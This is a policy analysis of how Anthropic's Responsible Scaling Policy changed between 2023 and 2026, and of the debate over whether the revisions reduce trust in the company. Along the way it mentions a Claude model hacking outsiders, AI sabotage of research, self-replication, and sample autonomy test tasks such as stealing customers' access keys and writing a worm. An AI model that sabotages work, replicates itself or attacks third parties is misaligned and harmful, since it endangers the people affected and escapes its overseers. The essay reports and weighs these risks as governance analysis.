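Version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023) took effect on 19 September 2023. It centred on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 was for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 was for models such as Claude 2, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, directly caused by a model.

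The policy worked in four steps:

1. Anthropic tests a model for the abilities that define the next level, including during training.
2. If the model reaches the threshold, it needs the next level's safeguards.
3. Security safeguards protect the model's weights from theft, and Anthropic must have them in place before it continues training. Deployment safeguards, such as automatic detection of misuse, must be in place before anyone uses the model, including Anthropic's own staff.
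4. If Anthropic doesn't have the safeguards, it pauses.

Anthropic designed the tests to give early warning. It promised to test a model every three months and whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. The tests were supposed to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. A model that just missed triggering one test would have about four times as much effective compute by the next, so it should trigger that one before reaching the danger point at about six times.

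The autonomy test used tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic's provisional examples included setting up a fake copy of its own service to steal customers' access keys and writing a worm that spreads to badly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and reached the threshold by passing half the tasks.

If a model reached a threshold before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, it would not resume until it had defined the next level and put that level's security in place. If a model had already gone past the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Customers would keep access to older models during a pause.

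### Version 1.0: the promises around the pause

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic said it was adopting the RSP unilaterally. It called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Anthropic made two other promises that supported that commitment. It would manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, and it would define each level before reaching the one below. This meant writing the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Otherwise, it could have trained a model with new dangers before deciding how to recognise them.

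Version 1.0 had no general exception that let Anthropic relax its standards when competitors were careless. When Anthropic measured how much risk its model added, it would not count other companies' language models as part of the baseline. It reasoned that a dangerous model from a rival would not make a dangerous Claude acceptable.

The policy had one stated exception, for an extreme emergency. Anthropic's example was a rogue state whose reckless AI development was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe that AI could help defend against. In that case, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

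The board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so nobody could reasonably have read it as permanent. But a general power to amend gives much less warning than a clause stating that the company might lower its standards in response to competitors' behaviour.

### Version 2.0: more flexible tests and a clause about competitors

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. It changed ASLs to refer only to sets of safeguards, not to models. Separate "capability thresholds" determined when Anthropic needed to strengthen its safeguards.

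A model crossed the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic then had to meet the ASL-3 standards for both security and deployment. A model crossed a new threshold for AI research if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

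Anthropic defined that acceleration as making two years of progress, at the average 2018–2024 rate, in one year. It estimated that computing power for frontier models had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year, that better algorithms had contributed a further factor of 2.8, and, more informally, that improvements after training had contributed a factor of about 3. Together these multiply to about 35 times a year, so two years' progress is 35², or roughly 1,000 times.

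In one respect the policy became stricter. Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was well below each threshold, and if it couldn't, it would act as though the model had crossed it. But it also loosened several requirements:

- **Self-replication.** Early signs of this ability no longer triggered ASL-3 automatically. They became a checkpoint that prompted further testing, because Anthropic now thought that abilities at this level did not need ASL-3 safeguards.
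- **Testing interval.** The three-month limit became six months. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones.
- **Safety margin.** Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure.
- **Temporary safeguards.** If Anthropic lacked the ASL-3 measures, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve quicker or simpler ones that gave the same level of assurance. If these were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights, depending on which kind of safeguard was missing. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security, until that security was in place.
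- **Money for a pause.** The promise to manage finances disappeared. Anthropic promised instead to rehearse a pause and to warn internal stakeholders that one might happen. It did not list this among the notable changes in its changelog.

Some of these changes followed lapses that Anthropic itself disclosed. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still lists what it found when it reviewed its first year under the RSP. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late, had run some tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance.

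Version 2.0 also added checks on the company. Anthropic promised to have outsiders review, roughly once a year, whether it had followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. It also promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. Three months after the dispute over its severance agreements, it promised that no non-disparagement clause would prevent people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed.

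The clause about competitors first appeared in this version, in a footnote to the rule on policy changes. Anthropic said it might lower its own required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

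From October 2024, the pause commitment depended partly on what competitors did. Someone who read only the executive summary could easily have missed this, because Anthropic still described the RSP there as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic kept the footnote unchanged in both 2025 versions.

### The 2025 revisions: the next level and insiders

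Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 31 March 2025. It added a higher weapons threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Under the working definition, a model met this threshold if it let a team with the skills of new biology PhDs perform nearly as well as a world-class state bioweapons team. Anthropic expected this threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards but left their details to a later update.

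It also split the AI research threshold in two. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher would require ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. A model that dramatically accelerated progress would require at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop even states from stealing the weights. In version 2.0, Anthropic had expected to need protection against states for the whole AI research threshold, especially in the case of dramatic acceleration. The split made the security requirement firmer at the higher threshold and weaker at the lower one.

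In the same version, Anthropic openly abandoned its promise to define the next level before reaching the current one. It explained that dangerous abilities don't naturally arrive in discrete levels, so the promise added needless complexity. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

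The explanation is reasonable, since a model might be dangerous in biology long before it is dangerous in AI research. But outsiders could check whether Anthropic met the old promise's deadline, which was to have the ASL-4 tests ready when it trained its first ASL-3 model. Under the new promise, Anthropic could reconsider its list and decide that nothing needed adding.

Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard's coverage of theft by insiders. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and all state-compromised ones.

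This change was larger than it sounds because Anthropic defined a "sophisticated insider" as anyone, regardless of skill, who had continuing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. "Basic" insiders were those without such access. The standard therefore no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal a model, though Anthropic could still choose to guard against them.

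Anthropic argued that theft was not the main danger at this level. Its concern about weapons was that large numbers of people would get access to a model without safeguards, and it saw a widely shared jailbreak as a more likely cause than a stolen copy. Only a few employees might be able to steal the weights, so Anthropic thought excluding them made little difference to the risk. At the lower AI research threshold, its main concern was that a model would sabotage work inside the company.

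This differs from version 1.0, where Anthropic said that a malicious or careless actor with a stolen ASL-3 model would create a significant risk of catastrophe. The new argument about large numbers of users is plausible, but it depends on the thief not publishing the weights, since that would give everyone a copy.

### Version 3.0: company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced most of this structure on 24 February 2026. It listed four thresholds and, for each, set out what Anthropic planned to do regardless of what other companies did and what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

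The recommendations mention SL4, a demanding security level defined by the research organisation RAND.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
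| Helping expert teams to make new kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the systems won't commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
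| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and test alignment systematically | Protect against top-tier states and company insiders, including the chief executive; show that models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |

For known weapons and for sabotage, Anthropic expected to meet the industry recommendation itself but did not guarantee it. The two columns differ most in the other rows. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have required at least ASL-4 security. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommended security at about that level to everyone but did not promise to provide it alone.

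Anthropic described the reason as a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while developers with weaker protections continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. The 2023 policy dealt with the risk from Anthropic's own models, while the 2026 policy focuses on the total risk from all developers.

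Anthropic also stopped using ASLs to organise future requirements. It asked developers to make strong arguments for safety instead, but acknowledged that companies may have very different ideas of what counts as a strong argument. It thought the best solution was probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and decide which arguments were good enough. If this took the form of national regulation, Anthropic wanted countries to harmonise their standards.

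The thresholds also no longer covered radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic did not add one for cyberattacks, which it had kept under continuing assessment since 2024. It replaced version 1.0's figures for catastrophic risk with a description of the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. This describes what the safety community fears most, but makes it harder to tell whether a particular disaster would count.

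### When Anthropic would still pause

Version 3.0 includes an appendix of stricter commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic said these were meant to keep it in line with the industry recommendations when it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same. In version 2.0, Anthropic had started with a commitment of its own and allowed an exception if rivals were careless.

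In other cases, the decision depends largely on Anthropic's judgement. The company promised to explain publicly whether it believed the benefits of training and deploying its models justified the risks. Earlier versions required action if a specific safeguard was missing, however valuable the model was, but this approach lets Anthropic continue without the safeguard if it thinks the benefits are large enough.

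Version 3.1, effective 2 April 2026, clarified that Anthropic could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the RSP did not require it. Some readers had apparently wondered whether version 3.0 restricted this. The clarification doesn't replace the old commitment, because a company can pause without a policy that allows it. Under version 3.1, Anthropic could delay its November 2026 training run, but it could also go ahead unless another provision prevented it.

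### Risk Reports, the Roadmap and external review

Anthropic replaced some of the fixed requirements with a promise to tell outsiders more about its models and plans. It would publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and explaining how dangerous abilities, possible attacks and safeguards fit together. The report would also cover any internal model that posed significant risks beyond those of the public ones, including at least those Anthropic used for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

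That is a real addition, because Anthropic uses some unreleased models internally. But Anthropic decides which other internal models are risky enough to include, and it can redact sensitive details.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists Anthropic's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company described them as public goals rather than hard commitments, and said it would openly grade its own progress. It can change a goal, but said it would try not to make one easier just because it had missed it. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects and finished an internal report on using data-retention policies to improve safeguards. Both goals were fairly easy to verify inside the company, since each required only starting or writing something.

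Anthropic also aimed to have credible outsiders review its Risk Reports. For the AI research threshold, it planned to use at least one reviewer who was expert, candid and disinterested. Such reviews examine the company's reasoning about risk, which the procedural check promised in 2024 did not cover. METR's criticism of the February 2026 report shows how useful they can be.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

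Besides the statement about pausing, version 3.1 clarified that to cross the AI research threshold, AI would have to double the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. METR's October 2026 estimate of a doubling at Anthropic doesn't show whether a model has crossed this threshold, because METR used a later baseline than the RSP's, which is 2018 to 2024, and counted causes other than AI.

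Version 3.2, effective 29 April 2026, gave the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust the authority to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It also requires Anthropic to brief them regularly. Before then, the Trust's formal role in the RSP was mostly to receive reports and advise on changes. The trustees can now intervene in a dispute about safety without replacing directors.

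In version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and refined how it updates its assessments of individual models between regular Risk Reports. It said the revised threshold would track the relevant threat better. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, followed on 8 July and kept the same main sections, including the appendix on competitors.

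### Legal requirements in separate documents

The RSP is voluntary, and Anthropic says it did not design the policy to cover every legal obligation. The company handles additional or different legal requirements in separate compliance frameworks. It gives California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, as an example, because such laws can define catastrophic risk with specific thresholds, while the RSP uses the term in its ordinary sense.

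According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, company safety frameworks provided a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But not every statement in the RSP is legally binding. A compliance framework written to meet a statute can leave out the RSP's recommendations to the industry and the voluntary goals in its Roadmap. It may also contain legal duties that the RSP doesn't, so someone checking what Anthropic must do needs to read both documents.

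### Old and new wording

| Point | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | 1.0: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | 3.0, on the industry recommendations: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Competitors | 1.0, on the baseline for measuring risk: "should not include the effects of other companies' language models" | 2.0, if a rival lacks equivalent safeguards: "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
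| Defining the next level | 1.0: "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models" | 2.1: "We have decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" |
| Insiders outside the ASL-3 security standard | 2.1: "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | 2.2: "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| AI that dramatically accelerates AI research | 2.1, on required security: "At minimum, the ASL-4 Security Standard" | 3.0: "we cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced" |

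## What the policy revisions say about Anthropic's trustworthiness

Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, then withdrew the promise. Critics conclude that its promises are unreliable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, thinks the original promise was a mistake and that correcting it was the honest thing to do. Both views could be right, because a company can be at fault for making a promise and still be right to drop it.

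### What employees said about the old policy

Oliver Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. He had been asking them about the earlier impression that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier. In almost every conversation, he says, they contrasted that vague assurance with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Some told him that Anthropic aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't.

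These are one man's memories of private conversations, but some written evidence supports them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an exchange in which a critic complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic answered that the critic clearly hadn't read it, and quoted the sentence in which the company committed to pausing. After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka replied that the text had never included the most important condition, which was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, since they could change the policy if they didn't.

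Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, is more persuasive because he criticises himself. He says that much of version 1.0, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be, though he thinks Hubinger's comment is a poor example of this. He calls this poor judgement and counts himself among those who acted poorly.

Mowshowitz concludes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". He thanks Anthropic for saying so openly before it broke a rule, and he expects it to do better than its least careful rival, but only because he thinks its leaders will choose to. He wants employees to stop calling the new policy's promises commitments. He argues that only public anger enforced the old ones, so people who excuse the change as sensible take away Anthropic's reason to keep its next promise.

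Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He wants the company to stop scaling, but not merely because the policy required it. He faults Anthropic for publishing the policy at all and for benefiting from people's belief in it.

### Whether requirements loosened just before they applied

Mikhail Samin argued in his November 2025 post, three months before version 3.0 appeared, that Anthropic had a pattern of weakening the RSP when a requirement became inconvenient, sometimes without announcing it. His best example is the change on insiders in version 2.2, which took effect about a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need ASL-3 protections. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who has worked with Anthropic, thought the change might significantly lower the level of security the company had to provide.

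Samin also says that Anthropic removed its promise to define the next level's tests from the policy in October 2024 but didn't acknowledge this until March 2025. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) doesn't list the removal among the notable changes of October 2024.

Anthropic releases models so often that almost any policy revision will fall close to a launch. Whether the revised requirement was about to apply is more informative.

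| Revision | Main change | Nearby release or deadline | Was a requirement about to apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Looser testing rules; clause about competitors | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7 days later | Anthropic had just missed the testing deadline by 3 days; ASL-3 did not yet apply |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Open end to the promise to define the next level's tests | Claude Opus 4, 52 days later | Yes |
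| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Less protection required against insiders | Claude Opus 4, 8 days later | Yes |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | No unilateral pause; lower AI research threshold removed | Claude Opus 4.6, 19 days earlier | Probably soon |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Narrower reading of the AI research threshold | Mythos announcement, same month | Unclear |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | More power for the Trust | None | No |
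| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Redefined threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | General release of Mythos-class models, June | Unclear |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold redefined again | Cut-off date of the August Risk Report, 7 days later | Possibly |

The two 2025 revisions fit Samin's pattern best, and version 3.0 fits it in part. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write a case about the model's goals. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks after that statement.

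But Opus 4.6 can't have prompted the rewrite. Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, and Thomas says staff could read early discussion of something similar that January. Anthropic had also published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk, which covered some of the same material, before it removed the requirement.

Even a sincere company would make many of its revisions near a deadline, because people often discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to follow it. This explains less well why the changes made just before a requirement applied mostly relaxed it.

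Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 in May 2025 counts against the pattern. It applied them without evidence that the model was dangerous enough to need them, because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. It had narrowed the security standard first, but it still accepted a burden that it could have argued was unnecessary.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. He has a large personal stake in the company through his marriage to Daniela Amodei. Habryka still exempts him from the charge of overselling, saying that Karnofsky's comments to him on the subject have been clear and consistent.

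According to Karnofsky, the original aims were to push companies to work harder on safeguards, to test practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause was never a core goal. When METR introduced the idea in 2023, it suggested that companies leave themselves an exception in case less careful rivals rushed ahead.

Karnofsky thinks a public target does the most good when it is ambitious but achievable. His main example is Anthropic's work against jailbreaks. To stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons, the company had to build filters into its products, keep them cheap and fast to run, deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked, and decide who could have an exemption. Many of the people it needed for this work had other priorities. The RSP gave them a common goal, and Karnofsky believes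 Anthropic would not have achieved the same robustness without something like it.

In Karnofsky's view, the higher safety levels worked badly because nobody could reach them in time. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might reach the ASL-4 thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have protection against state-backed thieves by then without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down about as much in some other way. He didn't think Anthropic should do that alone. Anyone assessing a model therefore knew that an unfavourable answer could stop the company. He says this harmed its risk assessments as well as its planning.

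The evidence also did not arrive in the form the policy assumed. Nine months after Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards, and despite a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk from the models was high. Karnofsky thinks pausing on the evidence it had would have made the company look alarmist and helped its rivals raise money and recruit.

He answers the charge that Anthropic broke a promise by pointing out that it always reserved the right to revise the policy, and says he expected a first attempt at something so new to change fundamentally. He also rejects the idea that the company can rewrite its rules whenever it likes, since this revision took about a year. But he concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to rules it couldn't later change, and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

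Anthropic's right to revise the policy is a weaker defence than the argument about distorted incentives. The forum writer aysja replied, and Mowshowitz agrees, that people expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the rule that gave the policy its purpose.

The argument about incentives is sound, but it applies to every safety rule that burdens a company. If a company decides for itself whether such a rule applies, it has a reason to decide that the rule doesn't. Anthropic could have addressed this by letting outsiders judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. Instead, it removed the most burdensome consequence of crossing one. This makes it easier for Anthropic to assess its models candidly, but it also makes an unfavourable assessment less likely to change what the company does.

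### GovAI's change of mind

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund wrote GovAI's analysis of version 3.0, which gives their own views and not the centre's. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because they thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, deploying without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They doubt that Anthropic would face the same scrutiny if it admitted high risk in a Risk Report but defended its decision to go ahead.

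They became more positive after studying the policy more closely. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise by pausing, and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and use the exception for careless competitors, which would tempt it to claim that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. They preferred the third option and valued the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, especially the reports' coverage of internal models.

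They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they lost less than someone who had relied on the promise. They also fault Anthropic for failing to correct the widespread belief that the promise was binding. They think the company could easily have promised more, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. And they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the greater openness. Their final judgement depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how its rivals respond.

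### How much the revision should change a reader's mind

By Bayes' rule, how far the policy revisions should change trust in Anthropic depends on how much more likely they would be if Anthropic were untrustworthy than if it were trustworthy. Here "trustworthy" means that Anthropic meant its promises and would abandon one only for reasons it honestly thought were good.

All the following numbers are invented. Suppose a reader was 60% confident that Anthropic was trustworthy. She thinks a trustworthy company would have made the 2026 revision with probability 0.5, and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.8. Her new confidence is:

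(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.30 / 0.62 ≈ 48%

She should trust the company less than before, but the revision alone gives her no reason to write it off. If she keeps the other inputs and changes only the chance that a trustworthy company would revise, she gets very different results:

| Chance that a trustworthy company would revise | Confidence after the revision |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% |
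| 0.2 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 63% |

Karnofsky's position belongs near the bottom of this table. If any sensible company would have overhauled its first policy after seeing how the thresholds worked in practice, the revision is almost no evidence about Anthropic's sincerity. Aysja's position belongs near the top, because she thinks a company that meant what it said would have changed the details but kept the central rule. They can agree on all the policy's dates and wording and still reach opposite conclusions.

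Eliezer Yudkowsky says he never had any confidence in the RSP, and that AI companies break burdensome promises as soon as they have to act on them. If he is right, sincere and insincere companies would both almost certainly have revised their policies, so the revision doesn't help us judge which kind Anthropic is. It would support his general view of AI companies, which may matter more, but it would be weak evidence about how Anthropic differs from the others.

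The answer also depends on how one describes the evidence. Anthropic dropped a promise, but it announced the change before it had to choose, for any model, between pausing and breaking its word. An untrustworthy company might have preferred to keep the attractive wording and ignore it later. If the probability of an open, early withdrawal were 0.5 for a trustworthy company and 0.4 for an untrustworthy one, a reader's confidence that Anthropic is trustworthy would rise from 60% to about 65%. This is the strongest reason to count the announcement in Anthropic's favour, and even Mowshowitz partly accepts it.

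The employees' assurances are separate evidence, but they count against Anthropic. Suppose that a trustworthy company would have let its staff oversell the policy with probability 0.3, and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.6. A reader who had put the probability that Anthropic is trustworthy at 48% would then lower it to about 32%. How Anthropic talked about the promise while it was in force could therefore matter more than the decision to withdraw it. But the revision looks worse partly because of what employees had said, so treating the two pieces of evidence as independent probably exaggerates their total effect.

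### Three charges that people merge

**The claim that the new policy is worse** is about safety and doesn't depend on Anthropic's sincerity. The relevant evidence is the safeguards the company builds without the threat of a pause, the quality of its Risk Reports, and what other companies copy. Thomas thinks version 3.0 is a substantial improvement on version 2.2, though he felt something like grief for the spirit of the original. Mowshowitz doubts that embarrassment over a missed goal will push Anthropic as hard as the prospect of having to stop. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on openness, but worried that without fixed thresholds danger could rise slowly without setting off an alarm. The evidence so far doesn't settle the question, because version 3 has been in force for less than a year and nobody can observe how Anthropic would have behaved under version 2.

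**The old policy was oversold.** This charge is largely proved, because Karnofsky's and Thomas's admissions support Habryka's account, as does Anthropic's own wording. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the RSP "a public commitment", although the exception for competitors was already seven months old. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it called the RSP a "voluntary framework".

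How much harm the overselling did is less certain. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, told Thomas that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises at a time when governments were more open to firmer regulation. Thomas expected that some dismissal of critics had happened and agreed that the RSP had played some part in recruitment, though he thought the talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He disputed the claim about regulation, saying the aim had been to show that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them. Karnofsky was surprised by how few people had said exactly who promised them what and which decisions they had based on it.

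**Future promises are worth less.** The Bayesian calculation bears on some kinds of promise more than others. Thomas says that Anthropic follows its current policies, and that people are wrong to assume it has bound itself permanently. If he is right, a statement such as "we now run these filters on our public models" has lost little of its value, and outsiders can test part of it. A statement about what Anthropic will do in two years, when keeping its word might mean losing the lead, has lost much more. The company withdrew its main promise of that kind because of competitors, and competition will probably be fiercer by then.

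Whether Anthropic oversold the old policy is a separate question from whether the new one is good. Some defenders answer the charge of overselling by praising the new policy, and some critics treat proof of overselling as proof that the new policy is dangerous. Habryka accepts that the old policy had to go but still thinks Anthropic owes an explanation of why it made the promise.

### Conduct that would count for or against Anthropic

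The best evidence of a company's sincerity is conduct that is likely from a sincere company and unlikely from an insincere one. Publishing reports on time is weak evidence by that standard. Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026, just inside its six-month limit. The report covered the company's models as of 15 July, exactly 30 days before publication. Version 3.4 of the policy, adopted five weeks before the report came out, had begun allowing a gap of up to 30 days. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid rushed analysis of very recent changes, which is reasonable, but it used the whole allowance at the first opportunity.

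The AI research threshold is a harder test. Under version 3.4, one way for Anthropic to cross it is to make progress at twice both the pace it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. METR's October estimate of roughly doubled progress has limits, but it suggests that Anthropic may be close to the threshold.

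If Anthropic built a model that crossed the threshold, it would have to give outside reviewers almost the whole Risk Report if it had redacted important parts of the public version. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon build such a model, it would also have to make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, and delay development until it could do so or no longer believed it had a significant lead. Announcing that it had crossed the threshold while the evidence was still open to dispute would therefore be good evidence that Anthropic is sincere, while redefining the threshold a third time just as the figures approached it would be good evidence that it is not.

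Anthropic also decides whether its lead counts as significant. It would lose credibility if it told investors it was well ahead and then denied having a significant lead when the policy would require a delay.

Another test would come if Anthropic concluded that AI developers together were imposing a high risk on the world and went ahead partly because its own share was small. It has promised to acknowledge this, compare its safeguards with its competitors', and describe what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. If this reasoning played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the report. Admitting the risk plainly would hurt the company's standing somewhat with customers and shareholders. If Anthropic avoided the conclusion by redefining "high", that would suggest it still had the old incentive to understate risk under the revised policy.

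The Roadmap is a smaller test of Anthropic's trustworthiness. Anthropic has promised to keep past versions online, so outsiders can check whether it makes goals easier after missing them.

Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period at significant cost. Dario Amodei says the six-week delay to pretraining in November was costly, but whether six weeks counts as extended is debatable. Karnofsky says he has a private document describing when he thinks Anthropic should pause alone, and that he may adapt it for publication. If he published a version before any of those circumstances arose, outsiders could compare it with what Anthropic then did.

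## Lobbying, costly safety decisions and the list each side cites

On 16 October 2026, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill to regulate frontier AI. Many safety advocates thought the bill was far too weak. On 19 October Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, complained that Anthropic's reply to them was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. His criticism listed nine things the company had done. Dario Amodei answered two days later with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei's post soon had more than 800,000 views.

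### The two lists

Mowshowitz reprints Calvin's items and summarises what Amodei said about each.

| Calvin's item | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team | Ordinary business, older than his call for a slowdown |
| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | The same |
| Heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | The same |
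| Version 3 of the RSP, which dropped the unilateral pause | Needed for flexibility |
| A separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of models | Needed for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders | Could have been handled better |
| The comment "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have been handled better |
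| The draft federal bill | Could have been handled better |

Amodei took responsibility for the last three, though Mowshowitz reads him as thinking that the right number of such errors isn't zero. Amodei's answer to the first four doesn't really address the complaint. Calvin was asking whether Anthropic is more than a company trying to lead the race, and buying chips and automating research are ordinary business for such a company.

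Amodei's own list covers roughly the same year.

| What Anthropic did | Cost, according to Amodei |
|---|---|
| Supported California's SB 53 and other state laws | Political danger at a time when AI regulation was very unpopular |
| Put strict biological filters on its models | Blocked legitimate scientists; rivals advertise looser filters |
| Held back Mythos-class models for four months | Much of a several-month lead |
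| Called for government power to block models | Intense attacks |
| Stood firm against the Department of Defense | Possible serious damage to the company's future |
| Supported controls on chip exports to China | Trouble with partners it depends on |
| Refused to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Significant short-term business |
| Published long reports on risk | A great deal of staff effort |
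| Made a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund | The stock |

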